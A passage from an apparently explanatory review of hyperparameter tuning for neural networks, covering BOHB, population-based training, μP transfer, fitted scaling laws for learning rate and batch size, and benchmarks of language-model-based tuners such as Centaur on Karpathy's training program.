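Hyperband and ASHA still draw configurations at random. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) combines Hyperband's schedule with a version of TPE that models the hyperparameters jointly. It fits this model to results from the longest training length that has enough of them, so if short runs are misleading, longer ones eventually correct the model. BOHB also draws a fixed share of its configurations at random, which limits how much misleading short runs can slow the search. With five training lengths and a third of the draws random, it could be at most about 15 times slower than random search.

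On a six-hyperparameter benchmark that estimated losses from earlier training runs, BOHB reached Hyperband's final result 100 times faster than Hyperband did. Hyperband began well, but its lead over random search shrank as the search continued. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference between methods with real training on 25 machines. ASHA was 1.5 times as fast as BOHB on one task, although BOHB's final configuration was slightly better. On the task where training times varied widely, BOHB did worse than plain successive halving because it favoured configurations that were slow to train.

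### Population-based training

All these methods keep one configuration for the whole run, whereas population-based training changes hyperparameters while the models train. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) start a group of runs in parallel, each with its own random weights and settings. At regular intervals, each run compares its score with the others. In one version, a run in the bottom 20% copies both the weights and the hyperparameters of a random run in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and continues training.

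The result is a trained model and a schedule, the sequence of settings used to train its weights. For example, a learning rate multiplied by 0.8 ten times ends at 11% of its starting value. On a translation task, the method found a learning-rate schedule much like the one experts had tuned, with a sharp rise followed by a gradual decline. It raised the test score from 22.30 to 22.65 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

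The gains were larger in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Compared with random search on the same number of machines, population-based training raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level in a set of 3D environments, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. Some of the gain came from copying weights, which spreads a good strategy that one run found by chance. When Jaderberg and colleagues only copied weights, or only tuned hyperparameters, the gains were smaller than with both.

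Population-based training takes about as long as one run but needs a machine, or a group of machines, for every member. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend 20 to 40 members and used 32 for translation. That is practical for a small model, but a laboratory is unlikely to run 20 copies of its largest pre-training run. The method also cannot easily tune depth or width, because weights copied from a network of one shape do not fit another.

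Population-based training favours short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate usually improves the score at once, even when a high rate would lead to a better model later. Runs that lower it early therefore score higher in the next comparison, and the others copy them. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the effect on ImageNet, an image-classification dataset. Schedules from ordinary population-based training gave 71.7% accuracy, against 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule whose overall level they had chosen by random search.

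Their remedy splits the population into groups. One group pursues the best current score as before. The others are rewarded for weights that improve quickly once training continues with the settings of the next group, so they can keep a high learning rate for longer. This reached 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. An experiment with 50 members took 200 TPU-core-days, compared with four for a single run. (TPUs are Google's AI chips.)

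The interval between comparisons also matters, because shorter intervals favour runs that improve quickly. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) notes that papers on earlier variants use a fixed interval and do not discuss how to choose it.

### When early results mislead

Successive halving has the same difficulty with the learning rate. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and Liao, 2018) found that tuning for the loss after a short stretch of training chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. This happened even with stretches of 100 steps, which was fairly long for the gradient-based tuning methods studied.

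A high learning rate covers ground quickly, but its large steps then bounce around the minimum and keep the loss up. Only when the rate falls do the weights settle. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, use a simplified model of training in which, at a constant learning rate, the loss above its minimum is

L(t) = (a / τ)(1 − e^(−2t/τ)) + b e^(−2t/τ)

Here t is the share of the run completed, a is the strength of the gradient noise, and b is the starting loss. The weight-decay timescale τ is shorter when the learning rate is higher. The first term is the noise, which levels off at a/τ, and the second is what remains of the starting loss.

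Take a = 0.01 and b = 0.17, and compare a high learning rate (τ = 0.1) with one ten times lower (τ = 1). Both stay constant for half the run and then fall steadily to zero, as in Karpathy's default schedule. The formula gives the losses up to the halfway point, and letting τ grow as the learning rate falls gives the final ones:

| Share of run completed | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
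| 11% | 0.108 | 0.138 |
| 33% | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| 100% | 0.040 | 0.044 |

The trial with the high learning rate leads at first, then falls behind, and finishes best. In the example with 81 configurations, the last elimination comes after 27 of 81 units, or 33% of the run. If these two trials were among the last three, successive halving would discard the better one. With Karpathy's default schedule, every elimination would come before the learning rate began to fall.

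Each short trial could run a complete schedule, including the final fall in learning rate. But a trial selected to continue would then have to restart, because its learning rate would already have reached zero. The search then uses 405 units instead of 297, and the best learning rate still depends on the length of the run.

How often the ranking of trials changes during training depends on the hyperparameter. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the batch size and left weight decay unchanged, as is common, the normalised loss curves crossed and results halfway through were a poor guide to the final ranking. When they adjusted weight decay to hold the timescale constant, the curves stayed in order, and a quarter of the run was enough to identify the best batch size. The problem seems milder for warmup length. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), lowering the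 learning rate mostly preserved the ranking of different warmup lengths, and where the ranking changed, longer warmups moved up. That experiment used one random seed and a model with 100 million weights.

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) directly tested how crossing learning curves affect successive halving. The study used traditional classifiers and small neural networks on tabular data, and each round increased the amount of training data rather than the length of training. Successive halving almost always chose the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often with five whose curves crossed frequently.

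Early results can still be useful for removing very bad configurations. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) reports that judging each configuration after one epoch, a single pass through the training data, does surprisingly well on common benchmarks. Good and bad models separate early on these benchmarks, and the paper concludes that the field needs harder ones. Some of the large speed-ups from early stopping may therefore come from search spaces that contain many bad configurations. Language-model developers who start from sensible defaults mostly face the harder problem of choosing among several good learning rates.

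### Predicting the result of a full run

Instead of ranking trials by their current loss, one can predict where each will end. A learning curve plots loss against the amount of training, and a simple way to extend it is to fit a formula such as

loss(t) = c + d (t + e)^(−p)

where c is the level the curve approaches, and d, e and p describe how it gets there. The version of SMAC that beat Hyperband on house numbers stopped trials using predictions of this general kind. Yan and colleagues note, however, that such formulas often choose no better than the last observed value does. They found that about 14% of their curves had a significant irregularity, such as a loss that rises with more data, and the typical fitting error was over ten times larger on curves that did not steadily improve.

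Bergsma and colleagues take the shape of the curve from a smaller model instead. They found that large and small models have nearly the same loss curve when each curve is divided by its final loss, provided the models have the same learning-rate schedule, weight-decay timescale and number of training tokens per weight. Suppose a small model's loss 30% of the way through training was 1.15 times its final loss. If the large model's loss is 2.53 at the same point, its predicted final loss is 2.53 / 1.15 = 2.20. In practice they align a whole stretch of the curve, and when no small run matches exactly, a formula fitted to many small runs can supply the shape.

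They tested this by choosing the weight decay of two larger models. After 30% of training, they could use the prediction to pick a setting almost as good as the best for the model with 1.7 billion weights. For the model with 3.3 billion weights, they could do this after 10%. Early in training, choosing the run with the lowest current loss worked for the larger model but failed for the smaller one. With eight candidate settings, stopping every run at 10% and finishing only the one predicted to do best would use as much compute as 1.7 full runs instead of eight, or 3.1 if the prediction needed 30%.

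In *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026), Chen, Leong and colleagues apply prediction to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model for a particular task. Their method, JoBS, chooses the mixture of training data together with the settings of LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They presented it at a workshop of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference (Voss, *LLM Training Optimization Skips Full Training Runs*, 2026).

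A full run takes 1,000 steps and the whole search may use 50,000, so ordinary Bayesian optimisation can test 50 configurations. JoBS uses 30,000 steps for 30 full runs, spread evenly over the search space by a Sobol sequence. It then trains a small neural network to predict the score at step 1,000 from the configuration and the scores up to step 100. The remaining 20,000 steps allow 200 trials of 100 steps each. JoBS chooses these trials with a Gaussian process that treats prediction errors as noise.

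More full runs would improve the predictor but leave fewer steps for the search. The team calculates that the best number of full runs is about 25 to 35. Some older methods assume that a model's score only improves with training. That assumption fails here because a poor mixture of data can make the model worse at the task the longer it trains. JoBS learns from both runs that improve and runs that get worse.

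On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, JoBS raised the accuracy of a model with eight billion weights from 71.9% with default settings to 86.0%. The best combination of separate methods for choosing data and settings reached 75.2%. Those methods did not use benchmark scores during the search, so ordinary Bayesian optimisation with the same budget is a fairer comparison. JoBS beat Bayesian optimisation on all six language tasks, and also when the team removed the GSM8K training problems from the available data. But JoBS needs its 30 full runs before it can predict anything, which is practical for fine-tuning but not for the largest pre-training runs. It is not yet known whether one predictor can work for several tasks.

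## Predicting good settings instead of searching for them

A laboratory trains its largest model only once, so it cannot find the best settings by trial and error. Engineers infer them from smaller models instead. They can set up the network so that small and large models share the same best settings, or they can measure how the best settings change with scale and extrapolate. Other methods adjust the learning rate during training.

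### Copying settings from a small model

A proxy model is a small model that engineers tune in place of a large one. Simply copying its settings to the large model often fails, because the best learning rate changes with the width of the network. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, shows that widening a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 shifted its best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest.

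The reason is that wide layers add up more numbers. Under Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, each weight moves by about the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its weight, where n is the width. The starting weights are random, so many of these terms cancel, and a typical starting size of 1/√n keeps the sum about equally large at any width. The updates do not cancel, because they all push the sum in the direction that lowers the loss. One step therefore changes it by roughly

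change in sum ≈ n × η × typical input

With the same learning rate, a step at width 8,192 changes the sum 32 times as much as a step at width 256.

Dividing the whole network's learning rate by 32 would fix this, but the network would then hardly learn its embeddings. Each token looks up a single row of the embedding table, which involves no sum over the width, so updates to the table have the same effect in a wide network as in a narrow one.

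Maximal update parametrisation (μP) scales each kind of weight separately, so that every layer learns at about the same speed at any width. Suppose the proxy has a width of 256 and the target model a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as large. The settings change as follows:

| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
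| Embedding table | same | same | same | same |
| Hidden matrices | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | same | ÷ 16 |
| Output layer | ÷ 16 | ÷ 256 | same | ÷ 16 |

μP also divides the scores inside each attention head by the head dimension instead of its square root, because those scores are sums whose terms stop cancelling during training.

Under these rules, training approaches a fixed limit as the network gets wider. Two networks near that limit respond to the learning rate in almost the same way, so the same value works best for both. The wider one still ends with a lower loss, so the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. *Tensor Programs V* calls this difference a theoretical puzzle. The method depends on it, because there would be no reason to train the large model if a small proxy reached the same loss.

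The largest test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. Cutting the width to 256 gave a proxy with about 40 million weights. Tuning the proxy by random search took 7% of the compute used to train the target model. With the copied settings, the target reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with OpenAI's original settings. On benchmarks, it was comparable to the GPT-3 version with 13 billion weights.

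Some of this gain may have other causes. By mistake, the new run with the original settings represented word positions differently. The team also trained the tuned model with 32-bit numbers, while the comparison run used 16-bit ones, because the tuned model had numerical problems and often diverged.

A cleaner test used a translation model with 40 million weights. For the same compute, the team could try five configurations on the model itself or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median BLEU score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer, and the best scores were almost equal. When the team copied the settings without μP, training diverged. Transfer thus mainly saves compute, and it saves more as the target model grows, because the proxy can stay the same size.

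### Where transfer breaks down

The theory behind μP covers width. *Tensor Programs V* also reports transfer across depth, batch size and training length, but mostly in experiments on small models, and later work has found that each of these needs its own rule.

The best starting scale of the weights already failed to transfer well across depth in the original experiments. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the learning rate must shrink with depth to the power 1.5, so a network with three times as many layers would need about a fifth of the rate. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the usual remedy is to scale down these additions. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, multiply each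 one by

(target depth / proxy depth)^(−α)

where α lies between 0.5 and 1. Going from 8 layers to 24 then divides every addition by 3 if α is 1, or by 1.7 if it is 0.5. Earlier researchers had found that 0.5 worked less well, but the learning rate transferred with both values in these experiments. *DistP* (2026) extends transfer to training in which several copies of a model learn separately and combine their weights at intervals. The same learning rate stayed close to the best from 4 layers to 64.

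Weight decay interferes with μP because AdamW multiplies it by the learning rate. If μP divides the learning rate by 16, weight decay also shrinks the weights 16 times more slowly. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that on longer runs the learning rate transfers well only if the weights keep shrinking at the same rate, for example because the engineer multiplies weight decay by 16. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), weight decay makes the results of large models easier to predict but worsens their final loss when the number of steps is fixed. Some very stable ways of scaling the network allowed reliable transfer without weight decay.

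The best learning rate also moves with training length, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend the √k rule for batch size to cover it:

new learning rate = old learning rate × √(b / d)

where b is the factor by which the batch size grows and d the factor by which the number of training tokens grows. Weight decay changes by the same factor. Training on 16 times as many tokens with the same batch size therefore cuts both settings to a quarter. If the batch size also grows 16-fold, neither changes. The rule matched the measured optima closely, although the team expects it to fail for very large batches and tested only one learning-rate schedule and one dataset.

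With these corrections, the team could tune a small model in much more detail than usual, giving each of 13 kinds of component its own learning rate, momentum, weight decay and starting scale. Standard Bayesian optimisation often failed in this search space because the boundary beyond which training diverges has a complicated shape, so they searched at random close to the best configuration found so far. On a model with 50 million weights, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training as the per-component settings to reach the same loss. When the team copied the per-component settings to a model with 1.3 billion weights and 420 times the compute, the speed-up fell to about 1.3-fold.

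### Fitting formulas to many runs

One can also leave the network as it is and fit a formula to past runs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 language models from scratch, which took nearly a million GPU-hours. For each model size and amount of data, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and recorded the best pair. On logarithmic axes, the best values lay close to straight lines. That gave two power laws, which they call Step Law:

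learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

N is the number of weights outside the embedding table, and D is the number of training tokens. The fit used 1,912 runs of models with 60 million to one billion weights.

For a model with one billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this case out of the fit and trained 120 models to test the prediction. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best they found, while formulas from earlier studies gave losses 0.4% to 1% above it. When they changed the training data, for instance to mostly code, Step Law's settings still came within 0.25% of the best loss.

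The K2 Team's largest model, with 375 billion weights and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, is far outside this range. Step Law predicts a learning rate of 0.00011 and a batch size of 19 million tokens for it, and the team used 0.00014 and 33.5 million. The prediction is surprisingly close for such a long extrapolation, though nobody knows the model's best settings.

Researchers disagree about whether the learning rate should rise or fall with more data. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted models with up to three billion weights and found that it falls. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, found that it rises in very small models. The sign seems to depend on what happens to the batch size:

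| Study | Batch size as data grows | Best learning rate with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | grows | × 2.0 |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | grows | × 1.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | fixed | × 0.45 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | fixed | × 0.32 |

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows larger steps, but this explains only part of the difference. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) predicts that if the batch size scales as D^p, the best learning rate scales as D^(p − 0.75). With Step Law's p of 0.571, the learning rate exponent would be −0.18, so the learning rate should still fall slowly as D grows, but Step Law's fitted exponent is +0.307.

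The learning rate schedule may account for some of the rest. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup, while Li and colleagues lowered it to a tiny fixed value. When Li and colleagues instead ended at a tenth of the peak, the best peak learning rate was lower. It seems wise to use such a formula only with the schedule used to derive it.

Formulas also become less accurate outside the range of the training runs used to fit them. On models with 0.25 to 2 million weights, Romanyukov and colleagues found that the learning rate predicted by Step Law was typically four times too high. A power law still fitted well, but with different constants. They used a single random seed and a dataset of simple children's stories, so model size may not be the only cause.

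Errors matter more at the upper end. Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained models with 22 to 707 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens for *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026). The best learning rate for large runs was higher than a straight-line extrapolation from the smaller runs. In one case the predicted rate raised the loss by only 0.0066, but making up for that would have taken 17% more compute. By this measure, an error of 1%, or about 0.02 on a loss near 2, would take much more compute to offset.

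They obtained much better predictions by extrapolating the effective learning rate, which is how much each step changes the direction of the weights. For most weight matrices, the direction matters and the overall size does not, because normalisation layers rescale signals inside the network. In the same case, extrapolating the effective learning rate reduced the extra compute from 17% to 1.2%. The prediction used 13% of the compute of a full sweep. Their sweep covered ten learning rates, so this equals 1.3 full training runs, which is too much for a laboratory's largest model.

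Developers also fit their own formulas. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) fits one for the learning rate, based on tests of six learning rates on models with 2 to 16 billion weights. As a check, the engineers applied the formula to Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model. It gave a learning rate of 0.00035, while Kimi K2's developers had used 0.0002. The report calls this agreement only suggestive. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a formula that predicts the loss from model size, number of steps and batch size, then derives the best batch size from it.

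Zhou and colleagues compared a fitted learning rate with transfer by μP. They trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens each, and the fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a final stage with a falling learning rate, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the fitted rate and 42.2% with transfer.

One reason may be that newer networks need μP less. Many normalise the signals that enter the attention scores, and in these networks the scores did not grow out of control with width, even under standard scaling. When Zhou and colleagues removed this normalisation, the problem returned. They also found no benefit from separate learning rates for four groups of weights. This seems to contradict the Apple team led by Mlodozeniec, but that team divided the network more finely and also tuned other settings.

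### Setting the learning rate during training

The most direct way to adjust the learning rate during training is to calculate its gradient. If the last step was θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ₋₁, where g is the gradient of the loss, then

∂ℓ(θₜ)/∂η = −gₜ · gₜ₋₁

A hypergradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to a hyperparameter, in this case the learning rate η. If two successive gradients point the same way, a larger step would have lowered the loss further, so the method raises η. If they point in opposite directions, the step was too long, so the method lowers η. The engineer now has to choose how fast η may change, but a poor choice there usually does less harm than a poor choice of η itself.

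Because this calculation covers only one step, it has an extreme form of the short-horizon bias that Wu, Ren and Liao measured, and it tends to lower the learning rate too early. Calculating the gradient through the whole run avoids the bias, but the computer must then store or reconstruct the weights at every step, and over a long run the gradient can become too erratic to use.

Learning-rate-free methods start from a result about simple, bowl-shaped losses, for which a good constant learning rate is

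η = R / (G √T)

R is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G is the size of the gradients and T is the number of steps. Only R is hard to know in advance. D-Adaptation starts with a tiny estimate of R. During training, it uses the gradients to calculate a minimum value for R and raises the estimate to that value. Prodigy uses a similar calculation but raises the estimate faster. The theory's guarantees don't apply to real neural networks, because their loss is not bowl-shaped. Engineers must also still choose the schedule and weight decay.

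Schedule-free training, which Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the need to lower the learning rate at the end. Averaging the weights over many steps steadies them in much the same way. The method maintains three versions of the weights. The base version z takes the training steps, x is a running average of z, and the gradient comes from a point between them:

y = (1 − β) x + β z

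The finished model is x. Training can stop at any time, so nobody has to choose the length of the run in advance, but the peak learning rate still needs tuning.

A learned optimiser replaces the usual formula for updating weights with a small neural network, which takes the gradients and their recent history and outputs the change to each weight. Google researchers trained the best-known one, VeLO, on many different small training tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute. The user only has to specify the number of training steps. VeLO works less well on models much larger than those in its training tasks, which limits its value for the biggest runs.

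Each approach removes some choices and adds others:

| Approach | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| μP with a proxy model | Tuning learning rates and starting scales at full size | Size of the proxy, a scaling rule for each kind of weight |
| Fitted formulas | Tuning learning rate and batch size at full size | Many smaller runs, a fixed schedule |
| Hypergradients | A fixed learning rate | Starting value and speed of adjustment |
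| D-Adaptation, Prodigy | Peak learning rate | Starting guess for the distance |
| Schedule-free training | Final fall in learning rate, length of the run | Averaging weight β |
| VeLO | Learning rate and schedule | Number of steps in advance, costly training of the optimiser |

### AlgoPerf: one configuration for every task

AlgoPerf, a contest organised by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target result on fixed hardware. On its "self-tuning" track, each entry must use the same configuration, apart from batch size, for all tasks, which range from translation to predicting the properties of molecules. An entry may adjust its other settings during a run, but the time this takes counts against it. The track's name does not refer to models that tune themselves.

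Schedule-Free AdamW won this track in the first contest. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the winning entry and the baseline, a conventional AdamW variant, each used a single configuration. Such entries still have hyperparameters, but their developers choose them once for all tasks. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) compares the winner with Prodigy and with Mechanic, another method that sets the learning rate automatically. Schedule-Free AdamW reached the target on seven of eight tasks, while Prodigy and Mechanic each reached it on at most five.

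*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, which tested 13 entries on nine tasks. An entry that was fastest on every task would score 1.0. A corrected version of Schedule-Free AdamW won with 0.568, while second place scored 0.519 and the old baseline 0.451. The winner reached six of the nine targets but missed the one for language modelling. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

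The winner's lead is weaker evidence for new methods than it looks. The second-placed entry nominally used a newer optimiser called AdEMAMix, whose extra mechanism switches on gradually over 500,000 steps. The training runs lasted at most about 113,000 steps, so the mechanism hardly switched on and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. The ranking also depends on the exact targets. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 10% easier, the winner fell to third, behind a version of itself in another programming framework and an AdEMAMix entry that did use the new mechanism.

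They also measured how much using a shared configuration slows training. For each of four algorithms, they tried 100 configurations on all nine tasks. Choosing the best configuration for each task, instead of the best one overall, raised the average speed 1.5-fold for the AdamW variant and 2.1-fold for Muon. Picking the best of 100 results probably inflates these figures a little. The learning rate was consistently one of the two most important settings. For the AdamW variant, the best learning rates for two speech-recognition models barely overlapped, even though both models trained on the same dataset.

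## Language models as tuners in a fixed search space

Unlike TPE or CMA-ES, a language model can use the meaning of a hyperparameter's name, so its first guess can be a value that usually works. *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) reports that asking a language model for configurations improved the early part of a search over a few hyperparameters. *LLMS as in-context meta-learners for model and hyperparameter selection* (2025) reports that language models given a description of the dataset chose competitive settings without any search.

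However, a language model has no reliable summary of the search. CMA-ES condenses all its trials into a mean, a step size and a covariance matrix, which determine where it searches next. A language model receives the earlier trials as text. After 300 trials of Karpathy's program, that text would contain 4,200 settings and 300 losses, and the model would have to work out which regions are good each time it proposed a trial. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), tested whether open models use such results. When they shuffled the results on genetics and chemistry tasks, the models did no worse.

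### Proposing, predicting or assisting

The simplest approach is to show the model the earlier trials and ask it for the next configuration. AgentHPO, an early system of this kind, reads a task description, proposes a configuration and refines it after each trial.

LLAMBO keeps the Bayesian optimisation loop but replaces the Gaussian process with a language model. The prompt contains some earlier configurations and their losses, and the model predicts the loss of a new one. An acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next trial. A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty with a formula. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model's uncertainty, by contrast, is often badly calibrated.

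A language model can also work alongside a conventional algorithm. The algorithm keeps the record of the search, and the language model either overrides some of the algorithm's proposals or consults the algorithm before making its own.

### Nine methods on Karpathy's program

In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues compared all these approaches on the fourteen settings of Karpathy's program. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of GPU training time, in five-minute trials, and repeated every search with three random seeds. All methods started from Karpathy's default configuration, which scores about 0.991 bits per byte.

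Four of the nine methods were conventional: TPE, CMA-ES, SMAC and random search. Another four, two versions of LLAMBO and two agents, relied on a language model alone. The fixed-space agent proposes values for the fourteen settings, while the code-editing agent may change anything in the training script. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main language model was Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, and the team also tried larger and smaller models in some of the methods.

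| Method | Language model | Best loss (mean) | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9766 | 0.0008 | 13% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
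| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as in the original paper | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Fixed-space agent | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

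The fixed-space agent explored little of the search space. With every numerical setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between its consecutive configurations was 0.06, compared with 0.41 for TPE and 1.38 for random search. It stayed close to Karpathy's default for 289 trials and lowered the loss by less than 0.001, while TPE lowered it by about 0.014.

LLAMBO had the opposite fault. It made large jumps and ran out of memory nearly as often as random search. Ferreira and colleagues conclude from this that language models of this size struggle to keep track of a search. The original version's 48% failure rate supports their conclusion, because its prompts included the failed trials. The Optuna version's 61% rate is poor evidence, because that version hides failed trials from the model and chooses the window pattern at random.

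The team also concludes that avoiding crashes matters more than searching widely. The results for TPE and CMA-ES fit that conclusion, but SMAC performed nearly as well with a crash rate of 36%, and the fixed-space agent performed worst despite almost never crashing. Each crash took less than thirty seconds, and the trial counts and crash rates imply that every method in the fixed search space still completed roughly 245 to 290 trials. A high crash rate therefore seems mostly to indicate that a method has not learned where the good configurations are.

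The code-editing agent's results depended heavily on the choice of language model. In each trial, the model received the best script so far and the earlier results, and wrote a complete replacement script. With Qwen3.5 0.8B, the loss stayed at 0.991. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, produced code that failed in 87% to 94% of trials. With Opus 4.6, the agent matched the best conventional methods, although the agent could change the architecture and the optimiser, which TPE could not.

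### Centaur

Centaur runs CMA-ES throughout and lets the language model intervene in some of the trials:

1. CMA-ES draws a configuration from its cloud of candidates.
2. With a probability of 30%, the language model receives this configuration, the cloud's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 trials. It may then replace the proposal.
3. The program trains the chosen configuration for five minutes.
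4. CMA-ES updates its cloud with the result, whichever of the two made the proposal.

Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES because its internal state is easy to express in a prompt. The mean is a configuration, the step size is one number, and the covariance matrix has a labelled row for each setting. TPE's densities would be much harder to describe.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed full-context attention in every layer, a device batch size of 61, a total batch of 133,143 tokens and a scalar learning rate of 0.208. The language model switched to short attention windows, which need less memory, and raised the learning rate to 0.3. It also rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, which suit the hardware. The revised configuration achieved the best loss of that search so far.

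In practice, the 27-billion-weight model replaced every proposal it was given, and the smaller one replaced 95% of them. Ferreira and colleagues cite as a strength that the language model's trials produced a quarter of the improvements. But the model made 32% of the proposals in the search they examined in detail, so its trials were slightly less likely than those of CMA-ES to set a new best. The model's trials could still have helped by moving the cloud to a better region.

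The team also varied how often the language model intervened, mostly with two seeds for each share:

| Share of trials given to the language model | Centaur with 0.8B model | Centaur with 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

There was no clear pattern between 10% and 50%. At 80%, the larger model's result was almost the same as the fixed-space agent's, so CMA-ES could no longer make up for poor proposals.

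### How far the ranking holds

Several of the differences near the top are too small to be meaningful. TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002, but with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019, so we can't tell which is better. Centaur's lead over TPE with a model of 0.8 billion weights is also 0.0002, too small to establish the claim that a model of this size is enough for Centaur to beat every conventional method. Centaur with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. CMA-ES alone ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829 across its three seeds.

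The 0.0136 gap between TPE and the fixed-space agent is far larger than the seed noise, but the result comes from weak language models in a poor set-up. Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen3.5's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The fixed-space agent's prompt also demanded bare values with no explanation, so the model could not reason in its answer either. The main results include Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only in Centaur and the code-editing agent. The finding that conventional methods beat language models in a fixed search space therefore does not cover the strongest models of the time.

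The 24 hours also exclude the time the language models took to answer. If each answer took a minute, 288 five-minute trials would take 28.8 hours instead of 24. The delay would be shorter for Centaur because it calls the model in only 30% of its trials. It would hardly matter if each trial took several hours.

In May 2026 Ferreira and colleagues began extending the experiment from three seeds to between five and eight, and added Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. They announced the update on their project page with an "honest caveat" about the original results. They have also removed the detailed logs from their public repository because future models might learn good settings for this task from them.

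### Searches with few trials

Three hundred trials give a conventional algorithm plenty of time to learn. Other studies allow far fewer, and prior knowledge should matter more there. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested an agent built on Opus 4.6 that reads the training logs and error analysis, proposes a change, and keeps it only if the validation score improves. It stops after two rounds without progress. Three of Li's four tasks involve hyperparameters:

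| Task | Agent (mean of three runs) | Agent's trials | Best conventional result | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 16 settings | 85.2% | about 8 | 85.5% (random search) | 30 |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a language model, 8 settings | 92.4% | about 9 | 92.2% (TPE) | 20 |
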